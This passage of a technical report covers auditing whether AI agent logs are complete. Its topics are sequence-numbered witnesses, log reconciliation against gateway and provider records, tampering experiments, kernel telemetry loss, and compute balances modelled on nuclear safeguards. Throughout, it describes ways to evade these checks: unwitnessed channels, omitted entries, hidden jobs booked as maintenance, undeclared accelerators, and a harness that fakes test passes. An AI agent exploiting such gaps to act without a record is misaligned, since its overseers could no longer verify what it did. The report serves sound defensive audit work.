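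The independent writer must be accurate and outside the audited party's control. If the gateway sometimes fails to list a delivery, a perfect match between its list and the agent's log cannot show whether the agent logged the unlisted deliveries. If the audited party can edit the gateway's list, as in an audit of the whole firm, the list is just another of that party's own records, and the coverage corollary applies to it too.

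The model also assumes that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account holder. Without that assumption, the approval could have come from a colleague at an unlocked laptop or from the agent acting through the user's session. A matching grant would then show only that someone or something used the account, which is less than the firm claims, but a missing grant would still count against the firm.

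The result depends most heavily on the audited party's ability to omit an action without leaving a trace. If a mechanism removed that ability, an intact log would also be complete, so a seal would be enough to prove completeness. Engineers have proposed several such mechanisms.

### Sequence numbers

If a log contains entries numbered 1, 2 and 4, the auditor can see that entry 3 is missing. This works only if each event gets its number before anyone can drop it. If a harness numbers entries as it writes them and leaves out an embarrassing email, the next entry becomes number 3 and the log shows no gap.

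*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) therefore assigns the numbering to separate components called witnesses. They sit at five choke points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and task delegation. Each witness numbers the events on its channel, chains its entries and continually publishes fingerprints of them. Its signing key stays in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor meant to be isolated from the rest of the machine. If an operator later removes an entry, there is a gap in the numbers.

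Sardianos and colleagues concede that this guarantee covers only channels that have a witness. An action through any other channel leaves no gap, so the deployer must list the unwitnessed channels before claiming completeness. HANSARD requires the deployer to seal and publish that list, along with the list of witnessed channels, before the system starts. An investigator can then distinguish evidence that nobody planned to collect from evidence that has gone missing. But the deployer can list only the unwitnessed channels it knows about, and an agent may find others.

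A gap becomes visible only when the next entry arrives, so a missing final entry goes undetected. An operator who controls part of the logging system can still omit or invent entries, and Sardianos and colleagues think that only records from another organisation can expose this. Nobody has yet built HANSARD, and it is unclear whether the witnesses would be affordable at production volumes.

Bindschaedler and colleagues number events too, but they list completeness as an "explicit non-goal" of Agent Flight Recorder. Its guarantees begin when an event reaches the recorder. A reader can use the published fingerprints to detect a missing batch, but cannot tell from the log alone whether someone suppressed an event within a batch.

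### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is an entry that the logger writes at fixed intervals whether or not anything has happened. If it should appear every minute and none appears between 10:05 and 10:12, the logger was probably down or cut off, so the gap doesn't show that nothing happened. A heartbeat that includes the latest sequence number also lets the auditor detect a missing final entry without waiting for another event.

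Schneier and Kelsey's scheme achieves part of this effect through its opening and closing entries and regular contact with the trusted machine. They suggest matching the frequency of contact to the expected frequency of break-ins. A machine that might be broken into every minute should send its entries at least once or twice a minute, and one with a constant, reliable connection could send each entry as it writes it.

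A heartbeat is useful only if someone outside notices when it stops. Bindschaedler and colleagues make this point about their published fingerprints, which an operator could delay on purpose. A heartbeat also shows only that the logger was running. A harness that discards one kind of event, as SWE-agent does with rejected replies, could still send a heartbeat every minute.

### Attested hardware

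With remote attestation, a processor signs a measurement of the software it is running, and an outsider compares the measurement with that of a published version. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, as future work, running the gateway for tool calls this way. The attestation would show that the gateway was running the published code, so an auditor would no longer have to trust that the operator left the recorder on. They acknowledge that a stolen attestation key, or a way to bypass the protected area, would defeat it.

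Trusted hardware is harder to rely on here because the developer usually owns or rents the machines. Crosby and Wallach observe that such hardware has to withstand an attacker with complete physical access, and they prefer to make the logger prove its behaviour to auditors. Attestation also shows only which code ran, not whether that code logs everything. Dai and colleagues found logging gaps in the unmodified release of SWE-agent, so even a perfect attestation would have confirmed that the release was running without revealing the gaps. Someone would still have to read or test the code to find them.

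### "Complete by construction"

Tallam claims that audit records in his architecture are "complete by construction". A central component decides on each action an agent proposes, and controls on the network, identities, devices and data enforce the decision. The component writes one record per decision, and the controls add to it whether they enforced the decision. Completeness therefore does not depend on each programmer remembering to log.

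This is a sensible design, and the claim is true of decisions, but an action that bypasses the central component produces neither a decision nor a record. Tallam accepts that the architecture depends on the software that runs the agent, which must consult the central component at seven points between planning an action and recording it. According to Tallam, all current agent software allows this when the agent calls a tool, but little of it does when the agent forms a plan.

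The published tests do not settle whether an agent could act without leaving a record. They use a simulated agent and simulated controls, and none has the agent act by a route that avoids the central component. One test withholds some of the records from 1,000 invented workflows and checks that an auditor relying on the rest would never rule out something that happened. The deletion trials remove records that the software has already written. In those trials, adding a periodic outside confirmation of where the chain ends raised detection from 88.2% to 100%.

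Each record carries identifiers for related records, such as the request that led to it, so an auditor can notice when a record refers to another that is missing. But if an action was never recorded, there may be no other record that refers to it. For example, a coding agent that is allowed to run shell commands can write a script that sends fifty web requests and start it with a single tool call. The central component would write one record for that call, and the auditor would learn of the fifty requests only if something on the network had recorded them.

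## How is a log checked against a record someone else kept?

If a network gateway recorded the script's fifty web requests, an auditor can check the harness's log against the gateway's record, much as an accountant checks a company's cash book against its bank statement.

### The six steps

An auditor can reconcile an agent's log in six steps:

1. For each kind of event in scope, pick a choke point (a place that every event of that kind must pass) and obtain the record from whoever keeps it there.
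2. Decide what counts as one event.
3. Choose a matching key, meaning the fields that identify the same event in both records, and a time window within which the two timestamps must agree.
4. Normalise the formats so that the same content looks the same in both records.
5. Match in both directions, allowing each log entry to match only one event.
6. Sort the unmatched items by cause and look for evidence of each cause.

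The choice of choke point matters most, because two records can miss the same event and still agree. Dai and colleagues treat calling the model and acting on the environment as choke points, since every harness has to do both. In 84 of their runs, they enforced the first by blocking all network connections except those through a logging proxy, a program that relays traffic and records it. Without a restriction like this, an auditor has to assume that the agent used the route it was supposed to use.

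Two accurate records can count the same activity differently. A mail gateway may list one email to three people as three deliveries. Linux has an interface that lets a program submit a batch of file or network requests in one call. *uringscope* (2026), which describes a monitoring tool for that interface, therefore distinguishes events that occur once per request from those that occur once per batch. An auditor who compares a count of batches with a count of requests will find a large gap even when both records are complete.

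A request number is a convenient key for matching if both records contain it, but a harness that assigns the numbers may not give one to a request it doesn't log. A fingerprint of the content works better because anyone who has the content can compute it. The matching also has to be one to one. Suppose an agent sends the same status query ten times in five seconds and the harness logs nine of them. If one entry can match several events, all ten queries will match an entry and the missing entry will go unnoticed.

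Poor normalisation can make a complete log look as if it has missing messages. The coding agent opencode keeps its log in a database, and exporting it as text adds two layers of escape characters to every message. The script Dai and colleagues had prepared didn't decode them, so it reported between 7 and 36 missing messages in each of 28 unaltered logs. Once they decoded the export, it reported none.

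### A worked example

Suppose a firm claims that its research agent's log lists every web request the agent sent in March. The firm's IT department runs a gateway that decrypts outgoing traffic and records each request's time, destination and content fingerprint. The auditor first compares the two records' clocks, using a few hundred requests that clearly match in both. The clocks agree to within two seconds, so the auditor counts two entries as the same request if they have the same destination and fingerprint and their times differ by no more than five seconds.

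The gateway lists 10,000 requests from the agent's machine, and the log has 9,940 entries. The auditor finds 9,930 matches. That leaves 70 requests with no log entry and 10 log entries with no request.

| Unmatched items | Number | Explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests with no log entry | 52 | Retries, which the harness doesn't log separately | Each repeats a logged request after a failed attempt |
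| Requests with no log entry | 11 | Clock error at the end of the month | The entries are in April's log |
| Requests with no log entry | 7 | None | None |
| Log entries with no request | 9 | The connection failed before it reached the gateway | The log shows a connection error |
| Log entries with no request | 1 | None | The log shows a successful reply |

The auditor should require evidence for the retries, because any entry that appears twice can easily be explained as a retry. If the gateway's record shows that the first attempt succeeded, the repeat was a second action and may, for example, have placed the same order again.

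The clock error began when the agent's machine restarted at 23:55 on 31 March and its clock came back ten minutes fast. The harness recorded the last 11 requests of March as 1 April, so the auditor's extract of the March log left them out. Extracting an extra day at each end would have avoided the mismatch.

If a retry counts as part of the request it repeats, the gateway recorded 9,948 separate requests and the harness logged 9,941 of them, an action coverage rate of 99.93%. The other seven still matter, because someone who wants to hide something need only omit a few entries. If all seven were uploads to the same file-sharing site between 02:10 and 02:14 on 17 March, for example, the auditor would want to know which program sent them, whether the model initiated them and what the site received. The gateway's records may contain none of this information.

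The single log entry with a successful reply may be more serious. The harness may have logged a request that was never made, the gateway may have failed to record the request, or the request may have left the firm by another route. In the last case, not all requests pass through the gateway, so the total for March is unknown.

Comparing only the totals would have missed most of this. The totals differ by 60, although 80 items are unmatched, because the 10 entries with no matching request offset part of the 70 requests missing from the log. If the log had contained another 60 entries with no matching request, both totals would have been 10,000 and the same 70 requests would still have been missing.

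### Can a careful reader spot the gap?

Reconciliation is laborious. An auditor could instead have a person or a language model read the log closely for signs of tampering. Dai and colleagues tested this approach with 115 logs from five coding harnesses. They made one change to a copy of each log, which was an omission, a fabrication or a rewrite. Readers then judged the originals and the altered copies in separate sessions.

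The researchers kept refining the changes until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both versions side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time, which is not reliably better than guessing. A model from another vendor later picked the altered version 61% of the time.

| Reader | Flagged altered logs | Flagged logs with an entry removed | Flagged unaltered logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 39% | 5% |
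| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 22% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 83% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 35% | 10% |

The column on removed entries is the relevant one for completeness. DeepSeek flagged logs with a missing entry about as often as it flagged unaltered ones, so its flags were almost no help in detecting omissions. Gemini caught most omissions but also flagged two in five unaltered logs. The human participants were volunteers who knew the researchers, and experienced auditors might do better.

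Claude had the fewest false alarms, but even its flags would be hard to use if tampering were rare. If someone had altered 10 of 1,000 logs, Claude would flag about 5 of those 10 and about 51 of the other 990, so more than nine in ten of its flags would be false.

The researchers also asked two of the models whether aider's logs, including the 28 false ones, were faithful. Claude doubted 7 of the 14 logs that lacked a reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek doubted 8 of the 14 and 11 of 14 faithful ones. Neither could tell that something was missing. An invented sentence about passing tests was easier to catch. Claude flagged it in all 14 logs when asked whether they were faithful, but when asked only what had happened, it quoted the sentence as the agent's own report all 14 times.

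Logs are still useful for diagnosis. The three models correctly identified the fault the agent was working on in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the log, and in 17% or less when they had only the final code. However, they overestimated how well their evidence supported the answer. They labeled 87% to 96% of the passages they cited as resting on more than the agent's own words. A mechanical check of who wrote each passage found that only 41% to 69% did, and that check was generous because it counted tool output that the harness itself had filed.

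### A second record outside the harness

An auditor will rarely find a suitable second record already in place. Dai and colleagues found none in the sixteen frameworks they audited or in the earlier versions they examined. Fourteen of the sixteen kept no durable session log, or rewrote or deleted the log in normal use. People re-checked some of the audit's verdicts, but only those on other properties of the frameworks. The audit also excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

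The researchers built a second record, which they call a ledger. For this ledger, a logging proxy records every request from the harness and every reply from the model, and a monitor records every process that starts and every file that changes. A program compares the ledger with the harness's log to find omissions, which appear only in the ledger, and fabrications or rewrites, which appear only in the log. The program needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines for each log format to divide the log into units. A unit is a piece of text from the agent, the arguments of a tool call, or a tool's output.

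This comparison found all 28 of aider's false logs. Matching from the ledger to the log revealed the 14 missing replies, and matching from the log to the ledger revealed the 14 invented sentences. Neither direction revealed any of the errors found by the other, so an auditor who matched only one way would have missed half.

The comparison also uncovered the gaps in SWE-agent's logs. In the 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the model sent 412 tool calls, and 37 of them (9%) were missing from the saved logs. Of these, 21 came from replies that contained several calls, 14 had an argument that SWE-agent rejects, and two are unexplained. SWE-agent refused the 35 explained calls, so they changed nothing on the machine, but an auditor studying what the model attempted would not know about them. Across 365 unaltered logs from five harnesses, the checks found 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 from SWE-agent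 and two from aider.

To test the method more fairly, the researchers altered logs that they had not used to develop most of the rules. The program had access to only one log at a time, as an auditor would.

| Model that drove the agents | Omissions found | Rewrites found | Fabrications found | All alterations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (five harnesses) | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 109 of 115 |
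| GPT-5.5 (three harnesses) | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 64 of 66 |
| GPT-5.5 (two more harnesses, added later) | 21 of 21 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 23 | 52 of 56 |

The count of 21 omissions in the last row depends on decoding opencode's export. The researchers decided to do this only after the original script had found 3 of the 8 omissions for that harness.

### False alarms and the price of exemptions

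A harness legitimately logs some entries that the proxy never records. The most common is the last tool output of a run, which looks fabricated because the harness logs it but does not need to send it back to the model. The checking program therefore needs a list of exemptions, and the number of false alarms depends largely on that list.

In the runs with DeepSeek, the program flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs when it used only the exemptions that Dai and colleagues named in advance. After they read the logs and extended the list, it flagged one. Neither number is a good estimate of how often a new audit would flag unaltered logs, because the first list was unfinished and the second was fitted to the same logs. In the runs with GPT-5.5, the researchers fixed all the rules and exemptions beforehand, and the program found no apparent fabrications or rewrites in the 84 unaltered logs. The rules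 were strict enough to detect mismatches, since the program flagged all 199 unaltered logs when the researchers deliberately compared each with the ledger of a different run.

An exemption also leaves a gap in the check. One of the two alterations that the program missed in the 84 runs changed a failed test to a pass in a run's last tool output, where an exemption applied. An auditor who receives a reconciliation from a developer should ask for the list of exemptions, find out when the developer wrote each one, and count the unmatched entries it removed.

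The researchers also gave a language model the rules and asked it to write false entries that the rules would miss. It found one gap, which they closed. The repaired program caught all 50 attempts in the next round, but the repair added a few false alarms for one harness.

A harness that gives false information to both the model and the auditor is harder to catch. In one experiment, a modified harness changed a failed test result to a pass before the model received it. The proxy's record and the log then agreed, but both were wrong. The monitor on the machine had recorded the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether a program finished successfully. It detected the change in all 11 runs where the harness altered the result and raised no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs. A match between two records shows only that the same content reached both, so an auditor should ask what the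 source of each record could observe directly.

The ledger needs about 1.08 times as much storage as the logs it checks, including a copy of the logs themselves. The one the researchers ran used 2.78 times as much, because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the ledger kept each version. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call.

These results come from coding tasks that lasted at most seven minutes, on machines all run by one team. An agent working for days across several companies' systems would have more routes for its actions, and there would be more clocks to align. No one has measured how well the method works under those conditions.

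### Who else could have kept a record?

Most auditors will have to use whatever independent records already exist. Each possible writer can answer a different question about the seven unexplained uploads.

| Writer | Who usually controls it | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network gateway | The firm's IT department | Time, destination and size of each request, and its content if the gateway decrypts traffic | Actions inside the machine; traffic by another route |
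| Operating system | Whoever administers the machine, often the developer | Which program started, opened a file or made a connection | Events it drops under load; what the content meant |
| Model provider | The company that runs the model | Prompts and replies | What the tools did; calls to other companies' models |
| Receiving service | The outside company that the agent contacted | The request that arrived and the outcome | Actions that involve no outside service |

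A gateway's record is often the easiest of these to obtain. It covers every program that sends traffic through the gateway, but several programs on one machine can share a network address, so the record may not show whether the agent or a backup program sent the seven uploads. If the gateway doesn't decrypt traffic, the auditor also has no content fingerprint and has to match on time, destination and size, which makes false matches more likely.

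The operating system can identify the program because its core, the kernel, handles every request to start a program, open a file or use the network. Monitoring software can record these requests as they occur. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) compares ways of doing this on Linux and favors eBPF, a facility for running small monitoring programs inside the kernel. It also warns that eBPF's robustness depends on which kernel interfaces those programs monitor. An auditor should therefore ask for the list of monitored interfaces, because actions through other interfaces may go unrecorded. Whoever administers the machine can also switch off the monitoring, so in an audit of a developer this record is often not independent.

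### Operating-system logs lose events when the machine is busy

Even an honest administrator may have an incomplete record. Monitoring software usually holds events in a temporary memory buffer until a separate program reads them. When events arrive faster than the program can read them, the buffer fills and the software discards some events.

In *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023) measured how many system events three widely used Linux logging tools lost. They ran a script that generated events at controlled speeds for 30 seconds, then counted how many reached the log.

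| Tool | Events lost with 1 processor core | Events lost with 32 processor cores |
|---|---|---|
| Sysdig | 31–33% | 98.5–98.9% |
| LTTng | None | About 60–72% |

The third tool, Linux Audit, lost nearly all events once the script reached 1% of its top speed. The tools did worse on larger machines because each reads events with a single thread, which can use only one core at a time and falls far behind when 32 cores are producing events. Jiang and colleagues built an alternative that makes each program process its own events. It lost no events in their tests and slowed applications by an average of 6.58% compared with a machine without monitoring.

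Their script was an extreme case, but losses also occur in ordinary work. *Ellipsis* (2022) reports that, in a test on a small drone's flight-control software, Linux Audit lost events when the control task ran 200, 300 or 400 times a second, even with a buffer size of 50,000. Sekar, Kimm and Aich found in *eAudit* (2024) that existing Linux collectors lose most events under sustained load and slow the machine's work by a factor of two to eight. A Windows collector called Sealighter also lost data, starting in the second cycle of a test with many simultaneous tasks described in *Kellect* (2022).

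These losses can make genuine log entries look fabricated and let omitted actions go unnoticed. If the operating system's record is missing a random 30% of events, about 30% of the genuine entries in the agent's log will have no matching event. Any action that the agent's harness left out of the log also has a 30% chance of being missing from the operating system's record, in which case comparing the two won't reveal it. If the loss is 98.5%, as with Sysdig on the larger virtual machine, the chance that at least one of the seven uploads appears is only about 10% (1 − 0.985⁷). In practice, the losses come in bursts, so the record may be nearly complete for most of the day and almost empty while the agent compiles a large program.

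Before matching anything, an auditor should therefore ask how many events the monitoring software discarded, and when. Some tools don't keep count. *WOOTdroid* (2026), on monitoring Android phones, notes that a common Linux tracing mechanism overwrites older entries without warning, and that one missing network connection can break the trail from a suspicious download to wherever the data went. The tool in *uringscope* reports a count of lost events whenever it records individual requests. If that count is zero for 02:10 to 02:14 on 17 March, the record for those four minutes is worth matching. An apparently clean match for a busy period is weak evidence when the tool keeps no count.

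Newer designs may lessen the problem. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) presents a system that its developers consider practical under high load, partly because one version reduces the log inside the kernel before storing it. An auditor would still need to know which events the reduction removes, because they would be missing from the stored log even if the software lost nothing by accident.

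### The model provider's copy

If the seven uploads came from a request in the model's output, that request should be in the provider's copy of the conversation. This copy is not independent if the audited party is a model developer whose staff use its own models.

Whoever runs the ledger could rewrite it, but the 708 matching copies that Dai and colleagues retrieved guard against this. The program produced the same findings when it used the copies instead. The provider returned a smaller share of the calls for the two harnesses they added later, cline and opencode, with 192 of 268 for one and 234 of 316 for the other. Every returned copy matched, but more than a quarter of the calls had no outside record.

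The researchers requested each copy by its identification number. If an auditor takes those numbers from the developer's log, the provider can confirm only calls that the developer has already disclosed. To look for undisclosed calls, the auditor needs the provider's own list of all calls on the account. Even that list would omit calls to other providers or to models running on the developer's own computers.

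The copy also covers only the model's inputs and outputs, so it may contain the instruction to run a script but not what the script did.

### Receipts from the services an agent uses

The file-sharing site is in the best position to know what arrived. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that services such as this one should give the agent's owner a signed receipt for every request. His protocol, Sello, works as follows:

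1. The agent presents an access token, a signed digital pass that also contains the owner's public encryption key.
2. The service checks the token and carries out or refuses the request. It then writes a receipt with the type of action, the outcome, the time, and fingerprints of the input and output.
3. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with its own key and publishes it in a public log.
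4. The owner searches the public log for receipts that belong to the token, checks their signatures and decrypts them.

Neither the agent nor the company that runs it has the service's signing key, so they can't forge or change a receipt. Each receipt takes up less than half a kilobyte and needs only about half a millisecond of computing. An auditor could also use the fingerprints to match the harness's log to the receipts, by computing a fingerprint from the logged arguments and looking for the same one among the receipts.

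Under the protocol, the owner counts identical receipts from the same second as one event, to stop a service from issuing the same receipt twice. An agent that really did send the same payment instruction twice within a second would therefore appear to have sent it once.

The main weakness is that an action involving no outside service, such as deleting files on the agent's own machine, leaves no receipt. Contacting a service outside the scheme also leaves none. Figuera acknowledges that an owner who finds no receipts cannot tell whether the agent was idle or acted somewhere that issues none. A dishonest service could also work with the agent's operator to issue false receipts. Figuera suggests checking whether receipts from other services involved in the same task are consistent with them, but has not worked this out formally.

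The search in the last step can also miss receipts. Each receipt comes with proof that it is in the public log, but if the log's operator returns only ten receipts out of twenty, the proofs for those ten are still valid and don't reveal that the others are missing. Figuera lists three possible remedies, none of which the current version of Sello guarantees. The operator could sign a statement that the answer is complete, the owner could download and search the entire log, or services could publish each receipt in several logs run by different organisations.

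Services also have little reason to take part, and Figuera said none had when he published the proposal in May 2026. For now, an auditor who wants the file-sharing site's record of the seven uploads has to ask for its ordinary access logs, which the site may refuse to share or may already have deleted.

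## Can totals of computing time, tokens or bills reveal unlogged activity?

An auditor who cannot get a second record of each event may still be able to get a total. This could be the computing time available on a data centre's accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. It could also be the number of tokens, the small units of text that models process, that a model provider billed to an account in a month. The auditor subtracts logged use and any known idle time and losses from the total. The remainder should be close to zero. If it isn't, either something used the resource without being logged or one of the figures is wrong.

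Nuclear inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have used this kind of balance for decades to check that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons.

### How inspectors balance a nuclear plant

The method relies on the conservation of matter, as IAEA (1985) explains in *IAEA Safeguards*. The agency and the state divide a plant into areas where it is practical to measure everything that enters or leaves. The operator measures the material in an area, records what enters and leaves, and measures the material again at the end of the period. Inspectors verify both measurements.

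The result is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* gives the equation:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning, X is the sum of increases, Y is the sum of decreases, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. The bracket gives the expected inventory according to the books. If a plant starts with 500 kg of uranium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 950 kg and ends with 546 kg, the expected inventory is 550 kg and MUF is 4 kg.

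Whether 4 kg is alarming depends on the material's form. Sealed, countable items such as fuel assemblies should give a MUF of zero, so any other result needs investigation. Powders and liquids have to be weighed and sampled, and no measurement is exact, so some MUF is normal. It can also be negative, which means an apparent gain of material.

The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) lists the expected error for each type of plant, as a standard deviation relative to the amount of material. The error is 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for plutonium fuel fabrication, 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 25% for a separate waste store.

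### The smallest loss that a balance can detect

Suppose the errors in MUF are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The measured MUF scatters around zero if nothing is missing, and around M, with the same σ, if an amount M is missing. The inspector must choose a threshold above which MUF raises an alarm.

1. A normally distributed value lies more than 1.645σ above its mean 5% of the time. A threshold of 1.645σ therefore gives a false alarm in 5% of the balances where nothing is missing.
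2. A loss escapes detection if the measured MUF falls below the threshold. For this to happen only 5% of the time, M has to be another 1.645σ above the threshold.
3. The smallest loss that satisfies both conditions is 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ.

The multiple depends on the error rates the inspector accepts. For planning, IAEA's 1985 booklet uses a detection probability of 90–95% and a false-alarm probability below 5%, so 3.29σ corresponds to the top of its detection range. The 2022 glossary gives 1% as an example false-alarm rate. With 1% false alarms and 5% misses, the smallest detectable loss rises to 2.326σ + 1.645σ, or about 3.97σ.

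At a large plant, even a small percentage error can exceed the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. The IAEA treats 8 kg as enough that it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, put the usual accounting discrepancy at reprocessing plants at 0.5–1% of throughput. A pilot plant that processes 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year, about 1% of it plutonium, would have a discrepancy of 4 to 8 kg. Cochran argued that a state with a large commercial plant could divert 8 kg in about a month without detection. He wrote as a critic of the system, and inspectors supplement accounting with seals and cameras to detect unreported movements.

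### A balance for ten thousand accelerators

The same calculation works for computing time. A hypothetical developer with 10,000 accelerators has 10,000 × 30 × 24 = 7.2 million accelerator-hours over 30 days.

| Item | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|
| Available | 7,200,000 |
| Jobs in the log | 6,150,000 |
| Idle time | 710,000 |
| Failures and maintenance | 250,000 |
| Remainder | 90,000 |

Suppose the remainder has a standard deviation of 72,000 hours, or 1% of the total. Some of the error might come from jobs that reserve accelerators before using them, and some from rough estimates of how long broken machines were out of service. The alarm threshold is 1.645 × 72,000 = 118,440 hours, so a remainder of 90,000 raises no alarm. The smallest loss the auditor could expect to detect 95% of the time is 3.29 × 72,000, or about 237,000 hours, which is equivalent to 329 accelerators running all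 month.

A hidden job of 100,000 hours would probably go undetected. It would raise an alarm only if measurement errors added more than 18,440 hours to the remainder, which has a probability of about 40%. A 40% chance of detection might be enough to deter a cautious developer. The IAEA's 2001 glossary gives 90% and 20% as the high and low detection probabilities used in planning how many items to check. But an auditor could not call the log complete based on a test that misses such a job 60% of the time. A hidden job of 500,000 hours would almost certainly raise an alarm.

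All of this depends on σ, whose value here is invented. The IAEA can estimate measurement errors from operators' and inspectors' measurements of the same items over many inspections. An auditor visiting a data centre for the first time has no such history. If the auditor accepts the developer's estimate, the developer can overstate the error, which raises the threshold and makes a hidden job harder to detect.

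Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* shows why the same loss is easier to detect when the standard deviation is smaller. Calculating a separate balance for each smaller area is one way to reduce the standard deviation. If the data centre has ten halls of 1,000 accelerators and the error in each is still 1%, a job confined to one hall becomes detectable at about 24,000 hours. A developer could avoid detection by spreading the job across all ten halls if the errors have a common cause, such as software that starts its clock late everywhere.

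Adding up several months of totals helps detect repeated hidden jobs. Suppose the developer hides 100,000 hours every month. If each month's error is independent of the others, the errors partly cancel, and the accumulated loss passes the 3.29σ mark after six months. If the same error recurs every month, the accumulated error grows as fast as the loss, and the chance of detection stays at about 40%.

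### How a developer could make the balance come out right

An operator can hide a loss within the measurement error without falsifying any records. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). Its 2022 glossary also describes "MUF tuners", entries such as discards and transfers to waste that an operator can use to bring MUF to a convenient value if nobody verifies them.

Idle time and maintenance could serve the same purpose in a data centre. They total 960,000 hours in the example, nearly ten times the size of the hidden job. If the developer reported the job as maintenance, it would not appear in the remainder. The auditor therefore needs separate evidence for these deductions, such as the repair company's invoices or power readings from the racks reported as idle.

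A developer could also hide activity by overstating a real job. It could log a training run as 400,000 hours when it took 300,000, and use the other 100,000 for something else. The nuclear equivalent is to remove material from a container but leave its recorded weight unchanged, which an inspector can discover only by measuring the container again. For a training run, the auditor could repeat a short part of it on the same hardware and estimate how long the whole run should have taken.

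A balance of hours also misses an unlogged job that shares an accelerator with a logged one. If the logged job uses only part of the accelerator's capacity, the unlogged job can use the rest without adding to the total hours.

### Tokens and bills

Software can count tokens exactly, so the harness's total should match the model provider's if both count the same tokens over the same period.

Suppose an agent's log for March adds up to 412 million tokens but the provider's invoice shows 415 million. The 0.7% gap would be well within the error of the computing balance, but here it could represent 150 unlogged model calls of 20,000 tokens each. The auditor would first look for ordinary explanations, such as another program on the same account or a billing month that starts in a different time zone. The harness may also have discarded some replies, as SWE-agent does, and a provider that charges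 for generated text would normally still bill for them.

This check doesn't require message text, so an auditor can use it on a log that records token counts but not content.

An invoice that shows only the amount charged is less useful. At hypothetical prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, an unexplained $30 could mean 10 million input tokens or 2 million output tokens. Discounts and credits add uncertainty.

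Like the provider's copies of messages, the invoice covers only one account and is not independent when a model developer uses its own models. A customer's payment records may reveal a supplier the customer didn't mention, but they won't reveal a free service or a model running on the customer's own machines.

### Why a total can miss a single harmful action

An agent can do serious damage with very little computing. If the model needs one second on one accelerator to produce a tool call, about 850 million calls would fit within the 237,000 hours in the example. Even a much more accurate balance of computing time would not reveal a single call that emailed a contract to a journalist.

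A token balance is more sensitive, but it doesn't measure what the tools did. A call that starts a script uses the same number of tokens whether the script sends fifty web requests or fifty thousand. The totals would also agree if the harness recorded the correct token count for a reply but left out the tool call in that reply.

Totals of computing time are better at revealing a large undeclared training run than a single file deletion, because a large run has to use a lot of computing time. To find out whether an agent deleted a particular file, an auditor needs a record of file deletions, however accurate the totals are.

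### Hardware that the developer did not declare

A balance also depends on knowing how much computing time was available. If the developer has another 1,000 accelerators in a building it never mentioned, and doesn't log their jobs, their hours appear on neither side. The declared data centre can have a remainder of zero while the developer trains a model in the other one. The auditor might notice if the developer logged some of the undeclared work by mistake, because the log could then contain more hours than the declared accelerators could provide.

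The IAEA faced the same problem. In a 1985 booklet, it acknowledged that safeguards agreements covering all of a state's nuclear material contained no specific procedure for checking that the state's first inventory was complete. According to the booklet, the agency's statute did not allow it to search for clandestine activity. It could verify only that no material moved between the plants open to inspectors and any plants the state had left out.

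That changed in the 1990s, after undeclared material and activities were discovered in some states that had accepted these agreements. According to the 2022 glossary, the agency began a programme in 1993 to improve its ability to verify "not only the correctness but also the completeness" of declarations. The programme led to a model protocol in 1997 that states can adopt to give inspectors more information and access. Inspectors also collect evidence that does not depend on the operator's accounts. They wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and analyse the particles, which can reveal undeclared material or activities.

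Some nuclear safeguards agreements cover only listed items, while comprehensive ones cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, including material that the state failed to declare. An AI audit could also cover either one named data centre or all the computing that a developer owns or rents. A perfect balance for one data centre would be weak evidence about the developer's other computing.

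Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check large training runs that addresses undeclared chips directly. It is meant to give governments high confidence that nobody is using large numbers of specialised chips to break agreed rules on training. The design has three parts:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a copy of the model weights in its memory, which an inspector can later retrieve.
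2. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove how it produced those weights.
3. Authorities monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody can accumulate a large number of untracked chips.

The first two parts test completeness because the inspector starts with what a chip was doing and looks for a declared run that explains it. They could also find jobs that a balance would miss. In the example, the hidden 100,000-hour job takes up about 1.4% of the available hours. If an inspector drew 200 copies from random chips at random times, there would be a 94% chance that at least one came from that job, compared with a 40% chance that the balance would raise an alarm. This assumes that the developer has not tampered with the chips and cannot pass off the hidden job's weights as the product of a declared run.

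Shavit's scheme is a design with unsolved technical problems, unlike nuclear accountancy, which inspectors use routinely. One is a new variant of "proof of learning", the problem of proving that a particular training process produced a particular set of weights. The design deliberately excludes consumer devices. It deals with training, so it would not record what an agent did with its tools. It also needs a reliable list of chips to inspect. If tracking begins with new sales, authorities would have to find the chips developers already own some other way.

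## How complete are component inventories, and how is that measured?

Shavit's design needs a reliable list of chips, and an audit of a finished AI system similarly needs a reliable list of its models, datasets and software. Published figures for the completeness of such inventories vary widely, partly because people use the word for three different measures:

- Field completeness = required fields filled in ÷ all required fields, counted over the components that the inventory lists.
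- Component coverage = components in scope that the inventory lists ÷ all components in scope.
- System coverage = systems that have an inventory ÷ all systems that the organisation runs.

For logs, field completeness corresponds to record fidelity and component coverage to the action coverage rate.

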